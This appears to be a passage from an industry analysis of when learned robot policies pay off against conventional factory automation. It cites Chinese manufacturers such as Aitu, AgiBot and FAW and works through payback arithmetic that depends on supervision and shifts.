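Industry sources agree on which jobs have a high $F_c$ and a small $n$. Cang Yu, a vice-president of Galaxy General, told Gasgoo that even battery packs of the same specification may carry labels in different places depending on the car maker. Refitting a line for each variant takes so long that the next model change often arrives before the factory has recovered the cost. Cang's company sells the alternative, but Lu Peng, who directs final assembly technology at the car maker FAW, also described conventional robots as usually suited to a single scenario. AgiBot conceded in its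 statement on the livestream that traditional automation remains highly effective for fixed, fast and standardized processes.

Comparing a robot with a person can mislead when a fixed machine could do the job. In one trial, a robot tapped holes in aluminium seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker, according to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). But dedicated machines are good at tapping the same hole in the same part, so a general-purpose robot would need a further advantage, such as being able to switch to another part the same day.

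The case for learned policies is stronger with flexible materials, which conventional machines handle badly. The Chinese company Aitu builds robots that separate and position pieces of fabric for sewing. For one product category and one type of fabric, it claims a 97 per cent success rate at separating pieces, and it estimates that a robot pays for itself in about 18 months. This is the only payback estimate from any of these companies, and Aitu, which sells the robots, made it during production trials. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, told People's Daily Online that handling unfamiliar materials remains a key technical problem, so a change of fabric could bring new costs.

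Payback estimates depend heavily on supervision. If Aitu's 18-month estimate assumes that each robot replaces one worker and needs no attention, then adding one supervisor at the same wage for every three robots would cut the saving per robot to two thirds of a wage and lengthen payback to 27 months. A second shift would shorten that to about 13.5 months, provided that the robots kept running and had enough work. Remote help can be cheaper. If Ultra's robots need a person for 3.6 per cent of the time, one operator could in theory cover 27 of them, though the real number would be lower because several may need help at once.

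Lou says garment factories cannot recruit or retain enough workers. If a post would otherwise remain empty, the robot's value is the output the factory would have lost, which may exceed a worker's wage. A slow robot with a 97 per cent success rate can then be worth buying even if it would not pay for itself by replacing a worker.

The advantage of learning may also shrink as conventional programming gets cheaper. In the RESET experiments, coding agents wrote and revised ordinary control programs in simulation, and similar tools could reduce the hours an integrator charges for a product change. They would reduce the cost of fixtures and grippers less, but Siemens needed both for its learned policy too. Learning therefore saves the most on set-up when the robot can keep the same gripper and the parts can arrive without custom holders, as AgiBot claims for its tablets.
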